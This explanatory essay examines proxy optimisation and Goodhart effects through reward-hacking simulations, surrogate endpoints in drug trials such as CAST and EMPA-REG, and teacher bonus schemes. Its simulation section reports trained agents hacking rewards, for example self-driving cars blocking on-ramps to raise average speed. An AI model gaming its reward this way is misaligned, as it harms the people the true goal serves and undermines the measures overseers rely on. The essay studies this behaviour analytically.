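The true value V can fall only if the world allows some behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on V. Some worlds, such as the Atari game Breakout, are too limited to allow any. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. The score is a proxy for skilful play, and an AI trained to maximise it learns clever tricks and plays far better than people do.

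The match is imperfect because the bricks at the back are worth more points, so the AI tends to aim for them even if a person would prefer to finish the round sooner. But the AI can only move a paddle, and unless the program has a bug, no sequence of paddle movements earns a very high score through bad play. The proxy therefore causes a small shortfall at most, however hard the AI pursues it.

A system that acts in the wider world has far more options, and some of them may score well on the proxy while doing harm. But the number of states made no clear difference in the random worlds, so a larger world doesn't necessarily make things worse. The effect depends on whether the added options include harmful ones that the proxy rewards.

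### Simulations of traffic, disease and medicine

More realistic simulations have produced much worse results. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare each trained agent with a base policy, a sensible existing way of behaving such as a standard model of how people drive. They call U a proxy if it correlates with V in the situations the base policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs only when an agent trained on U ends up with a lower V than the base policy.

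They tested five simulations. In the table, higher numbers are always better, and each trained agent's result is the median of five runs. The last column shows the best result when they added a penalty for departing from the base policy.

| Simulation | Proxy (U) | V under the base policy | V after maximising U | V with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed, in place of commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
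| Pandemic | A score that leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | A score that favours cheap treatment over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | A small reward model, in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that appear to be watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

All five proxies caused a net loss when the agent maximised them without restraint. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers and used its cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway could then move quickly, which raised the average speed, but the cars on the ramps stood still and their commuting times grew without limit.

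Five losses out of five are compatible with the 19.3% because the proxies were not chosen at random. The traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations came from earlier studies of reward hacking, and the tomato world from a collection of AI safety problems. The comparison was also more demanding, because Karwowski and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour. A model of ordinary human driving is already fairly good, so an agent can lose more by abandoning it.

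The results do show that the size of the loss depends on how far an agent moves from familiar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guaranteed minimum for the change in V:

change in V ≥ (1/r) × (change in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here r is the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and both changes are measured in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the agent enters situations that are rare under the base policy. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly as before, and grows quickly when a rare situation becomes common.

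Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises U by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, V must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the minimum is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so V may have fallen. The penalty in the table's last column comes from this formula or a close variant. With a penalty of the right kind and strength, the same proxies that had caused the losses raised V above its starting level in all five simulations. However, the researchers needed the true reward to find the right strength.

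Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to remove this dependence on a single known true reward. Out of every possible V that has a given correlation with the proxy, they find the one that gives the agent's behaviour the lowest score, and train the agent to score as high as possible on it. These agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

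In one test, they generated 1,000 true rewards at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy in the traffic and pandemic simulations, by giving different weights to features such as commuting time and acceleration. They then scored the trained agents and the base policy on all of these rewards. The base policy had the lowest average score at every level, so careful pursuit of the proxy was, on average, better than keeping the base policy.

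The mirror-image argument helps explain this. Any V that correlates with U consists of a part that follows U and a remainder that does not. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives another value with exactly the same correlation. When U rises, losses from the remainder in one value are gains in the other, so they cancel when the two values are averaged. Liu and colleagues tested only agents trained with some form of restraint. As the correlation weakened, the agents' scores varied more and their advantage over the base policy shrank.

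### What random rewards can say about human values

Human values differ from these random rewards in several ways, some of which probably make 19.3% too low an estimate for real proxies. Karwowski and colleagues made each proxy by blending the true reward with another function, so most proxies contained part of the true reward. Commenters raised a similar objection to Armstrong's V′. The two functions in each blend were also generated by the same scheme, so they tended to be similar in basic respects, such as the benefit of reaching an end state quickly.

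In an MDP, each additional visit to a state is also worth as much as the one before, apart from discounting. People can have enough or too much of something, and as in the rifle example, they can lose simply by going past the best point. Random rewards of this kind cannot reproduce this loss.

Other differences point the opposite way. People often choose a proxy because they know a reason it should correlate with what they value, whereas the random part of each blended proxy had no such connection. The simulated agents at full pressure also pursued their proxy to its maximum, which few people do.

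For these reasons, the 19.3% is not the probability that a given human proxy will fail. It does show that an imperfect proxy and maximum pressure do not by themselves make a decline the usual result. If optimizing proxies for human values leads to a decline much more often than one time in five, the cause must be something the random rewards lacked, such as a particular structure in what people value or a better starting position.

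## Surrogate measures in drug trials

It can take years to find out whether a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, so companies often test a drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as heart rhythm, blood sugar or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The surrogate is the proxy U, and survival or quality of life is the true value V. When a later trial measures both, the patients who receive a placebo (a dummy treatment) show what would have happened if nobody had pursued the surrogate. People chose these surrogates because they had some reason to trust them, unlike the random rewards in the simulations.

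A good surrogate saves a lot of time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients who have had surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a protein that promotes growth. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time.

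### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across patients is not enough, because something else may cause both.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Under treatment, 60% of the slow-growing tumours shrink, as do 20% of the fast-growing ones. Five years later, 90% of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours are alive, whether or not their tumours shrank. Across both groups, 80% of patients whose tumours shrank are alive after five years, compared with 63% of the rest, because most of the tumours that shrank were slow-growing. A new drug that shrank twice as many tumours would look excellent, but 140 of the 200 patients would survive with or without it.

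Buyse and colleagues describe a real case that looks similar. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. Those patients had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than the others. But across 12 trials, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no cancer left barely predicted its effect on relapse and death.

The usual measure of this second relationship is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on the outcome that their effects on the surrogate account for. It ranges from 0, where effects on the surrogate are useless for predicting effects on the outcome, to 1, where they predict them perfectly. The table gives the figures Buyse and colleagues report.

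| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, breast cancer | Survival without relapse | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without relapse, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without tumour growth, advanced bowel cancer, older trials | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
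| The same surrogate, later analysis | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The two rows on bowel cancer show that a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In the older trials, patients whose tumours grew again had few other options. Later patients could switch to more effective drugs, so the first drug's effect on the tumour probably mattered less to how long they lived. A surrogate that predicted well for old drugs may also predict poorly for a drug that works in a new way.

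Doctors can also weaken the relationship between a surrogate and survival by acting on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, patients given a drug that leaves more of them with cancer may have the same survival as those given a better drug.

A low R² makes prediction unreliable, but doesn't mean patients do worse than expected. In the extreme case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is good for patients, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm patients even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated.

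### Fewer irregular beats and more deaths

After a heart attack, some people have early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether this saved lives.

The patients had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Before the main trial, doctors tested whether one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) reduced each patient's premature beats, the surrogate measure. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a patient could continue only if the drug removed at least 80% of the premature beats and at least 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. By March 1989,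 1,727 of 2,309 patients had met this condition. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which one each patient was taking.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months:

| Result | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
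|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The researchers continued the trial with moricizine, but stopped that early too because of excess deaths.

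This is a net loss, since the treated patients did worse than patients whose irregular beats were not suppressed. The drugs probably caused dangerous rhythms of their own. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) cites as evidence that the extra deaths continued throughout the trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a review, adds that treated patients did not have more arrhythmias or episodes of poor blood supply to the heart, but were more likely to die from them.

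The drugs could also have harmed many more patients than they could have helped. Only nine people in the placebo group died of arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, so even a drug that prevented every such event would have helped about 1% of patients over those months.

Accounts differ on how much warning there was. Pratt and Moye report that the companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of such a serious effect. According to the flecainide review, safety data from the early 1980s had linked the drug to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease, and this concern led to the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved flecainide for a more serious rhythm disorder before CAST tested its effect on survival.

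*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have wrongly applied the CAST result to many heart conditions that the trial did not study. CAST shows that suppressing premature beats with these drugs harmed people who had recently had a heart attack, but it doesn't show that suppressing them is harmful in itself.

### A small change in blood sugar and far fewer deaths

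EMPA-REG OUTCOME (Zinman et al., 2015) tested empagliflozin, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine, in people with type 2 diabetes who already had heart or blood vessel disease. The 7,020 treated patients, at 590 sites in 42 countries, received a 10 mg dose, a 25 mg dose or a placebo. They continued with their usual care, and the researchers followed them for a median of 3.1 years.

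The surrogate was HbA1c, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Most patients started with an HbA1c between 7% and 10%. After 12 weeks, HbA1c was 0.54 percentage points lower on the smaller dose than on placebo and 0.60 points lower on the larger one. After about four years, the differences had shrunk to 0.24 and 0.36 points, partly because patients on placebo were more likely to have received extra diabetes drugs.

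| Result | Empagliflozin (4,687 patients) | Placebo (2,333 patients) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 3.7% | 5.9% | −38% |
| Death from any cause | 5.7% | 8.3% | −32% |
| Hospital stay for heart failure | 2.7% | 4.1% | −35% |
| Heart attack | 4.8% | 5.4% | Not significant |
| Stroke | 3.5% | 3.0% | Not significant |

Zinman and colleagues explain that earlier research had not convincingly shown that lowering blood sugar prevents cardiovascular events or deaths, though it might bring a modest benefit after many years. They do not calculate how many deaths the change in HbA1c should have prevented, but given that research, a reasonable prediction would have been little or no effect within three years. Instead, deaths from any cause fell by enough that treating 39 such patients for three years would prevent one death.

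Other details suggest that blood sugar was not the main cause. The benefit appeared early in the trial, and *Sodium-Glucose Co-transporter 2 Inhibitors in the Failing Heart*, a review of this class of drugs, attributes it to fewer cases of heart failure rather than fewer blocked arteries. In a later analysis, cited in *Empagliflozin in the treatment of heart failure and type 2 diabetes mellitus*, changes in haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) best accounted for the benefit in heart failure. Such analyses can't prove causation, and Zinman and colleagues describe their ideas about the mechanism as speculative.

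The result comes close to reverse Goodhart but does not fit the definition exactly. HbA1c and survival had no common scale on which they matched in the ordinary range, so nobody can say precisely how much faster survival (V) improved than HbA1c (U). The gain also did not grow with the higher dose. Both doses reduced the trial's main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, by about 14% or 15%, but their effects on HbA1c differed so little that this is a weak test of whether improving the surrogate further increases the gain.

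### Routes that bypass the surrogate

A drug can affect the outcome through the surrogate or by other routes. In a simple model:

effect on V = (a × b) + c.

Here a is the drug's effect on the surrogate, b is the benefit to patients from each unit of improvement in the surrogate, and c is the drug's effect on patients by all other routes. A trial that measures only the surrogate measures only a. Suppose four drugs each improve a surrogate by 10 units, and each unit of improvement prevents one death per 1,000 patients.

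| Drug | Deaths prevented through the surrogate (a × b) | Deaths prevented by other routes (c) | Total deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | −40 | −30 |
| D | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The surrogate predicts that every drug will prevent ten deaths, but only drug A does. Drug B prevents fewer than ten, and drug C causes more deaths than it prevents, as the drugs in CAST did. Drug D does better than predicted, as empagliflozin did. b can also be zero, as in the example of the slow and fast tumours. Premature beats might likewise be only a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them would then not help.

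The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a well-known diagram of four reasons why surrogates fail. They have different consequences for patients:

- The surrogate is not on the path by which the disease causes harm. Improving it does nothing for patients unless the drug also works in some other way.
- The disease causes harm by several paths, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. Patients benefit less than the surrogate suggests.
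- The drug works by a path that the surrogate doesn't register. Patients can benefit more than the surrogate suggests.
- The drug does things that have nothing to do with the disease. These can be good or bad.

The last two allow for a better outcome than the surrogate predicts, although the diagram presents all four as failures. With diabetes drugs, the outcome depends heavily on the drug. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, rosiglitazone also lowered blood sugar, but European regulators later withdrew it over concerns about cardiovascular risk. The two drugs improved the same surrogate but had opposite reputations for their effects on the heart, so doctors could not have predicted those effects from the surrogate alone.

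How a drug's other effects change with the dose also matters. Buyse and colleagues consider a cancer drug that carries a risk of fatal side effects. If this risk stays constant while the drug's effect on the tumour increases, survival still lengthens, though the total benefit is smaller than it looks. If the risk grows in proportion to the effect on the tumour, it can cancel the whole benefit, however large that effect is. For V to rise and then fall as the dose increases, the harm must eventually grow faster than the benefit. Many drugs probably behave like this at high enough doses, but neither CAST nor EMPA-REG tested enough doses to show such a curve.

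### The average gap

Two trials cannot show which direction is more common. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (2013), Ciani, Buyse and colleagues looked for a general pattern in randomised trials published in six major medical journals in 2005 and 2006. They matched trials that used a surrogate as their main outcome with trials in similar areas of medicine that used a final outcome, meaning how a patient "feels, functions or survives". This left 84 surrogate trials and 101 final-outcome trials.

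Their main comparison used the 134 trials that counted events, such as deaths. For each, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad result with treatment divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. The average was 0.51 in surrogate trials and 0.76 in final-outcome trials. If 20% of untreated patients had a bad result, a ratio of 0.51 would mean that about 11% of treated patients did, and a ratio of 0.76 would mean 16%. The treatment was also significantly better than the alternative in 62% of all surrogate trials, compared with 37% of all final-outcome trials.

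Final outcomes also improved on average, so the average gap is a shortfall in benefit rather than a harm. Its size is uncertain. The odds ratios differed by a factor of 1.47 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.01). When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for whether each trial had run at a single centre, the factor fell to 1.28 and the interval included 1 (no difference). The interval also included 1 when they added trials that measured a quantity, such as blood pressure, instead of counting events.

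Even a perfect surrogate could produce a gap of this kind. Ciani and colleagues point out that surrogates are usually closer to the disease than final outcomes, so treatments tend to affect surrogates more. A drug might control cholesterol in half of patients and prevent a heart attack in only a few of them, exactly as doctors had predicted. The smaller effect on the final outcome is disappointing only if people expected the two effects to be equal.

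The comparison also cannot show how often outcomes were better than the surrogate predicted, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments. Counting such cases would require many trials that each measured both, with an advance prediction for each. Ciani and colleagues chose not to compare outcomes within trials, partly because a trial large enough to detect a change in a surrogate is often too small to detect a change in deaths. For the same reason, their average does not rule out harm from some of the drugs in the surrogate trials. They describe complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare, and their main example, the lung cancer drug gefitinib, did not involve extra deaths. The FDA approved gefitinib in 2003 because it shrank tumours, then restricted its use in 2005 after two later studies found no significant gain in survival.

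The trial-level analyses give some indirect evidence that surrogates err in both directions. To predict a drug's effect on survival, researchers fit a line through the results of earlier trials. The line runs through the middle of the results, so some treatments do better than the surrogate predicts and others do worse. When R² is as low as 0.03, the results vary around the line almost as much as they vary around their average. Outcomes better than a well-calibrated prediction are therefore common, and they seem surprising mainly because people remember the cases in which they had expected too much.

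More direct follow-up is scarce. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, from 2018, examined drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of surrogates. Effects were larger in the trials that supported approval than in later trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients. However, there were only three such later trials, and they probably did not test exactly the same treatment and alternative as the approval trials. For most of these drugs, nobody had published a trial that could show in which direction the surrogate diverged from the outcome.

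### How approval filters the evidence

Regulators and companies decide which drugs reach large trials, and their decisions bias the evidence. A drug that prolonged life without lowering blood sugar would not win approval as a treatment for high blood sugar, so nobody would count it as a case where the outcome improved more than the surrogate predicted, even though the gap would be larger than empagliflozin's. Empagliflozin reached the trial because it also lowered blood sugar.

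Companies usually abandon drugs that are obviously toxic in early tests, so the harmful drugs that remain are those whose dangers are rare, slow to appear or confined to certain patients. Approved drugs therefore probably make surrogate measures look safer to rely on than they would if doctors prescribed every drug that improved a surrogate.

Selecting drugs for a large effect on the surrogate also adds to the shortfall through the regressional mechanism, because it favours drugs whose early trial results were inflated by chance.

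Researchers are also more likely to run a large trial when they have doubts about a drug. The main aim of EMPA-REG was to rule out harm, because some doctors feared that diabetes drugs might damage the heart. Zinman and colleagues first had to show that empagliflozin did not raise the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke by 30% or more. Once the drug had passed that test, they checked whether it lowered the rate.

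## Paying teachers by test scores

Teachers who are paid by test scores know which results earn them a bonus and can change how they work to get it, whereas a drug acts on the body in the same way whatever measure of success researchers choose. Here the test scores are the proxy U and what children learn is the true value V. Nobody can observe learning directly, but researchers can give pupils other tests that don't affect teachers' pay. If scores rise on both kinds of test, pupils have probably learned more in general, but if only the rewarded scores rise, they have probably learned something of little use outside those exams.

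Two randomised trials in poor rural areas, one in India and one in Kenya, measured both kinds of scores and got different results. Both measure gains in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 up about four places.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on how much their own pupils improved in maths and language. In another 100, it depended on the average improvement across the school. Teachers in the remaining 100 received no bonus. The scheme paid a fixed sum for each percentage point of improvement above a minimum, and a typical bonus was about 3% of annual salary.

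The table shows how far pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the others, in standard deviations. The two-year figures cover both kinds of bonus. The five-year figures come from Muralidharan's follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), and cover pupils who spent all of primary school under the individual bonus.

| Subject | Did it count towards the bonus? | After two years | After five years |
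|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The average gain in the unrewarded subjects was about two-thirds of the gain in the rewarded ones after two years, and about nine-tenths after five. Learning in other subjects therefore improved, though slightly less than the rewarded scores did. The gains were smaller under the school-wide bonus, and were not statistically significant for pupils who spent all five years under it.

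Some of the gain in science and social studies may have come from real learning in the rewarded subjects, since a child who reads better will also do better on a social studies test. Pupils may also have become better at taking tests, a doubt that Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) raise about the Indian results in *Teacher Incentives*. They note that pupils also improved on questions in an unfamiliar format that tested understanding, but that some of the questions were multiple choice, where practice at taking exams can help. They also cite American research in which test preparation raised scores by 0.15 to 0.40 standard deviations. Similar effects in India could account for the two-year gains in the unrewarded subjects, but probably not for the gain of 0.52 standard deviations in science after five years.

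### Prizes in Kenya

Glewwe and colleagues ran their own trial in 100 primary schools in the Busia and Teso districts of western Kenya, all of which the education ministry had identified as needing help. In 1998, International Child Support (ICS), a Dutch charity, offered prizes to the teachers at 50 of these schools, chosen at random. It planned the scheme for one year, then extended it for a second.

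The prizes went to whole schools, either for high scores on the district's government exams or for improving on earlier scores. Each teacher of grades 4 to 8 at a winning school received a gift such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize.

To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, ICS counted every pupil enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed the exams got 0 in English and 15 out of 100 in each of the other subjects. A pupil who guessed every answer on a multiple-choice exam would probably have scored 25, so a school gained even when its weakest pupils took the exams.

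ICS also gave pupils its own free exams, which did not count towards the prizes. The table compares the prize schools with the other 50. Scores are in standard deviations and the other rows are in percentage points.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Government exams, pupils who took them | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
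| ICS exams, no prize | +0.05 | −0.02 | Not available for all schools |
| Share of pupils who took the government exams | +6.4 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| Share of pupils who dropped out | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Teacher attendance | −1.4 | +0.2 | Not reported |

Only the second-year rises in the prize formula and in exam participation are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rise of 0.14 on the government exams is not quite significant at that level.

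Most of the improvement on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to take the exams. The average exam score was 38, and an absent pupil was counted as scoring about 13 across the seven subjects, so each extra pupil who took the exams added about 25 points. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which raised a school's average by about 1.8 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. Higher scores among the pupils who took the exams added only 0.08 standard deviations. The extra exam-takers were already enrolled, and dropout hardly changed, so about two-thirds of the rise in the proxy had little to do with learning.

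Some of the remaining third was probably exam technique. In the second year, headmasters in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report extra preparation sessions. Teachers hold these sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, and tell pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the harder part of the ICS English exam, pupils in the prize schools did better on the four multiple-choice questions, but their advantage on the 70 written-answer questions was smaller and not statistically significant.

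The prizes had no visible effect on ordinary teaching. On unannounced visits, researchers found teachers absent about 20% of the time in both groups of schools. Of the teachers interviewed about the scheme, 75% said they had set more homework because of it, but pupils in the two groups reported about the same amount. Trained observers also saw no significant difference in how teachers taught.

After the prizes ended, the advantage on the prize formula almost disappeared, as expected once schools had no reason to push pupils to take the exams. The effect on exam scores is less clear. In a 2003 working paper, Glewwe and colleagues wrote that pupils did not retain their gains. The published version is more cautious because many pupils had left the sample by then, and the data are consistent with pupils keeping all of their gains, none of them, or anything in between.

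The Kenyan result is a shortfall in V, because the proxy rose while learning, as measured by the unrewarded exams, stayed about the same. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that pupils learned less than they would have without the prizes. Higher exam scores can also benefit a child even if they reflect only technique, since they help decide who gets a place at secondary school. Society as a whole doesn't gain from this, because a child who wins a place takes it from another child.

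### Cheating in Chicago

Teachers can also raise test scores without changing what pupils know. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000, and searched for classes that showed two signs together.

One sign was a large jump in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since pupils who have not learned anything cannot keep up a false score. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. In one class that showed both signs, scores rose by an average of 1.7 school years in a single year, compared with about one in a typical class, and then fell.

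Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true share is probably higher, because their method misses many moderate cases and subtler help such as extra time. When the school system made the tests matter more in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others.

They then checked the method by retesting some classes under conditions that made cheating impossible. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while other classes kept their gains. Much of the rise in U in the suspected classes had therefore come without any rise in V. The retest also suggests that most improvements in the other classes came without cheating, although it cannot show whether those pupils had learned anything beyond the test.

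Cheating probably explains little of the Kenyan result. Glewwe and colleagues report that teachers at one prize school conspired with exam monitors in the first year, and ICS disqualified the school for that year. A search for suspicious answers using Jacob and Levitt's techniques found little sign of cheating elsewhere.

Honest teachers can still produce very uneven gains. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's study of a scheme in Kentucky, where scores on the rewarded test rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but scores on another test rose much less. They also cite evidence that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests.

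### When rewarding one task harms another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out a general model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), with teachers as one of their examples. The model explains how the same kind of bonus can make people neglect their other work or do more of it:

1. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. For a teacher, the measured task might be exam practice and the other might be the rest of teaching.
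2. Without a bonus, the teacher still does some of each, out of concern for pupils or because some work is better than none. They stop where another hour of either task would cost them as much, in tiredness and lost free time, as they would get out of it.
3. A bonus makes an hour of exam practice worth more to the teacher, so they do more of it.
4. The extra practice changes how costly the other teaching feels. If the teacher is now more tired or has less time to prepare, another hour of it costs more and they do less. Economists call such tasks substitutes. If the practice makes other lessons easier to prepare, another hour costs less and the teacher does more. These tasks are complements.

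An invented example gives the sizes of these effects. Let x be the hours a week of exam practice that a teacher adds to their usual amount, and let y be the hours of other teaching they add. The personal cost of departing from the usual week is

cost = ½x² + ½y² + kxy.

The number k describes how the two tasks affect each other. It is positive for substitutes, negative for complements and zero if neither task affects the cost of the other. Suppose the bonus is worth 3 to the teacher for every added hour of exam practice. The teacher then chooses x and y to make 3x minus the cost as large as possible, which happens when

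x + ky = 3 and y + kx = 0.

The second equation gives y = −kx. Putting this into the first gives x = 3/(1 − k²).

The last two columns of the table show how much pupils learn if an hour of exam practice teaches them one unit. An hour of other teaching also teaches them one unit in the first of these columns, and three in the second.

| Relationship between the tasks | k | Added exam practice (x) | Added other teaching (y) | Change in learning, x + y | Change in learning, x + 3y |
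|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | +4 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| No effect on each other | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Complements | −0.5 | +4 | +2 | +6 | +10 |

The bonus adds four hours of exam practice whether the tasks are substitutes or complements, so the two cases can't be told apart from the practice alone, or from the scores that depend on it. Even with substitutes, learning falls overall only if the other teaching is valuable enough. When k is 0.5, an hour of it has to be worth more than two hours of exam practice. Doubling the bonus would double every change in the table, so where learning falls, it falls from the start, without the early rise seen in the reward-model experiments.

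Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer cannot measure one of them, a weak bonus or a plain salary may work better than a strong bonus. Competition is most severe when the worker cannot add more hours, because each extra hour on one task is then taken from another.

The Kenyan teachers were far from that limit. They were often absent, and when at school, many drank tea in the staff room during lessons. They could hold extra preparation sessions in their spare time without giving up any teaching. This would explain why scores on the unrewarded exams did not fall, and it roughly matches the middle row of the table. Teachers who already use all their time would probably have to cut something. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier American studies in which schools under pressure from tests moved effort away from untested subjects.

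The Indian gains in unrewarded subjects look more like the bottom row, but they do not prove that teachers worked harder on those subjects. If better reading helped pupils in social studies, their scores could have risen without any extra social studies teaching. That would be a complementarity in what children learn, whereas in the example, work on one task makes the other easier for the teacher. Teacher attendance in India did not improve, so any extra effort came from teachers already at school or from sessions outside normal hours.

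### Why the two trials differed

Test scores diverged from wider learning in both trials, but by much less in India. Part of this difference may be due to chance. Before adjustment for earlier scores, the second-year gain on the unrewarded ICS exams in Kenya was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.22. That range includes both of India's two-year gains in unrewarded subjects. Even within Kenya, the gains on the rewarded and unrewarded exams did not differ significantly. Glewwe and colleagues therefore cannot rule out moderate gains in learning.

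The prize formula is the best-documented reason why rewarded scores in Kenya rose so much more than unrewarded ones. Schools could easily raise their scores under the formula by getting more pupils to take the exams, and this produced about two-thirds of the rise. It does not explain why the unrewarded scores stayed flat, though, because having more pupils take the exams does not prevent them from learning.

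The two studies also measured wider learning differently. The Indian study used two subjects that carried no bonus. The Kenyan government exams covered all the main subjects, so the Kenyan study compared them with ICS exams in the same subjects. In the first year, when the ICS exams were also multiple choice, scores rose about as much on them as on the government exams. The gain on the ICS exams disappeared in the second year, when ICS switched mainly to questions requiring written answers. But teachers had also had a year to learn how the prizes worked, so either the new format or more targeted preparation could explain the gap. If the Indian tests rewarded exam technique more than the second-year ICS exams did, the Indian gains would look broader than they were.

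The Kenyan and Indian programs also differed in who earned the reward. Kenya used only school-wide prizes, while in India the researchers assigned individual and school-wide bonuses at random. The individual bonuses produced larger gains over five years, which is good evidence that the design of a bonus matters. A typical Kenyan school also had 12 teachers, more than most of the Indian ones, so each teacher had less influence over the result. But the Indian comparison concerns the size of the gains, and it is only a guess that individual bonuses also make them broader.

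Other features of the schemes could matter, but neither trial tested them separately. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, so a school that expected to lose had little reason to try, whereas Indian teachers earned more for each point of improvement. The size of the payments is a less likely explanation, since Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2% to 4% of a teacher's annual salary, close to the typical Indian bonus. The Indian programme ran longer, which gave learning more time to build up, but pupils there were already ahead in the unrewarded subjects after two years. Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that Indian and Kenyan teachers may have had different training, which could affect whether teachers who want higher scores know how to teach better or can only offer more exam practice.

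## Engagement and approval as measures of what people want

The researchers in India and Kenya could check rewarded test scores against a second test. Social media and chatbot companies have no second test of what users want, so they rely mostly on users' behaviour. They record clicks, replies and approving ratings, and adjust their products to get more of them. This behaviour is the proxy U. The true value V is what people would endorse on reflection, which researchers approximate by asking users directly or by measuring something most users care about, such as whether an answer is correct. U and V can come from the same person, who may click on a post and later wish they had never seen it.

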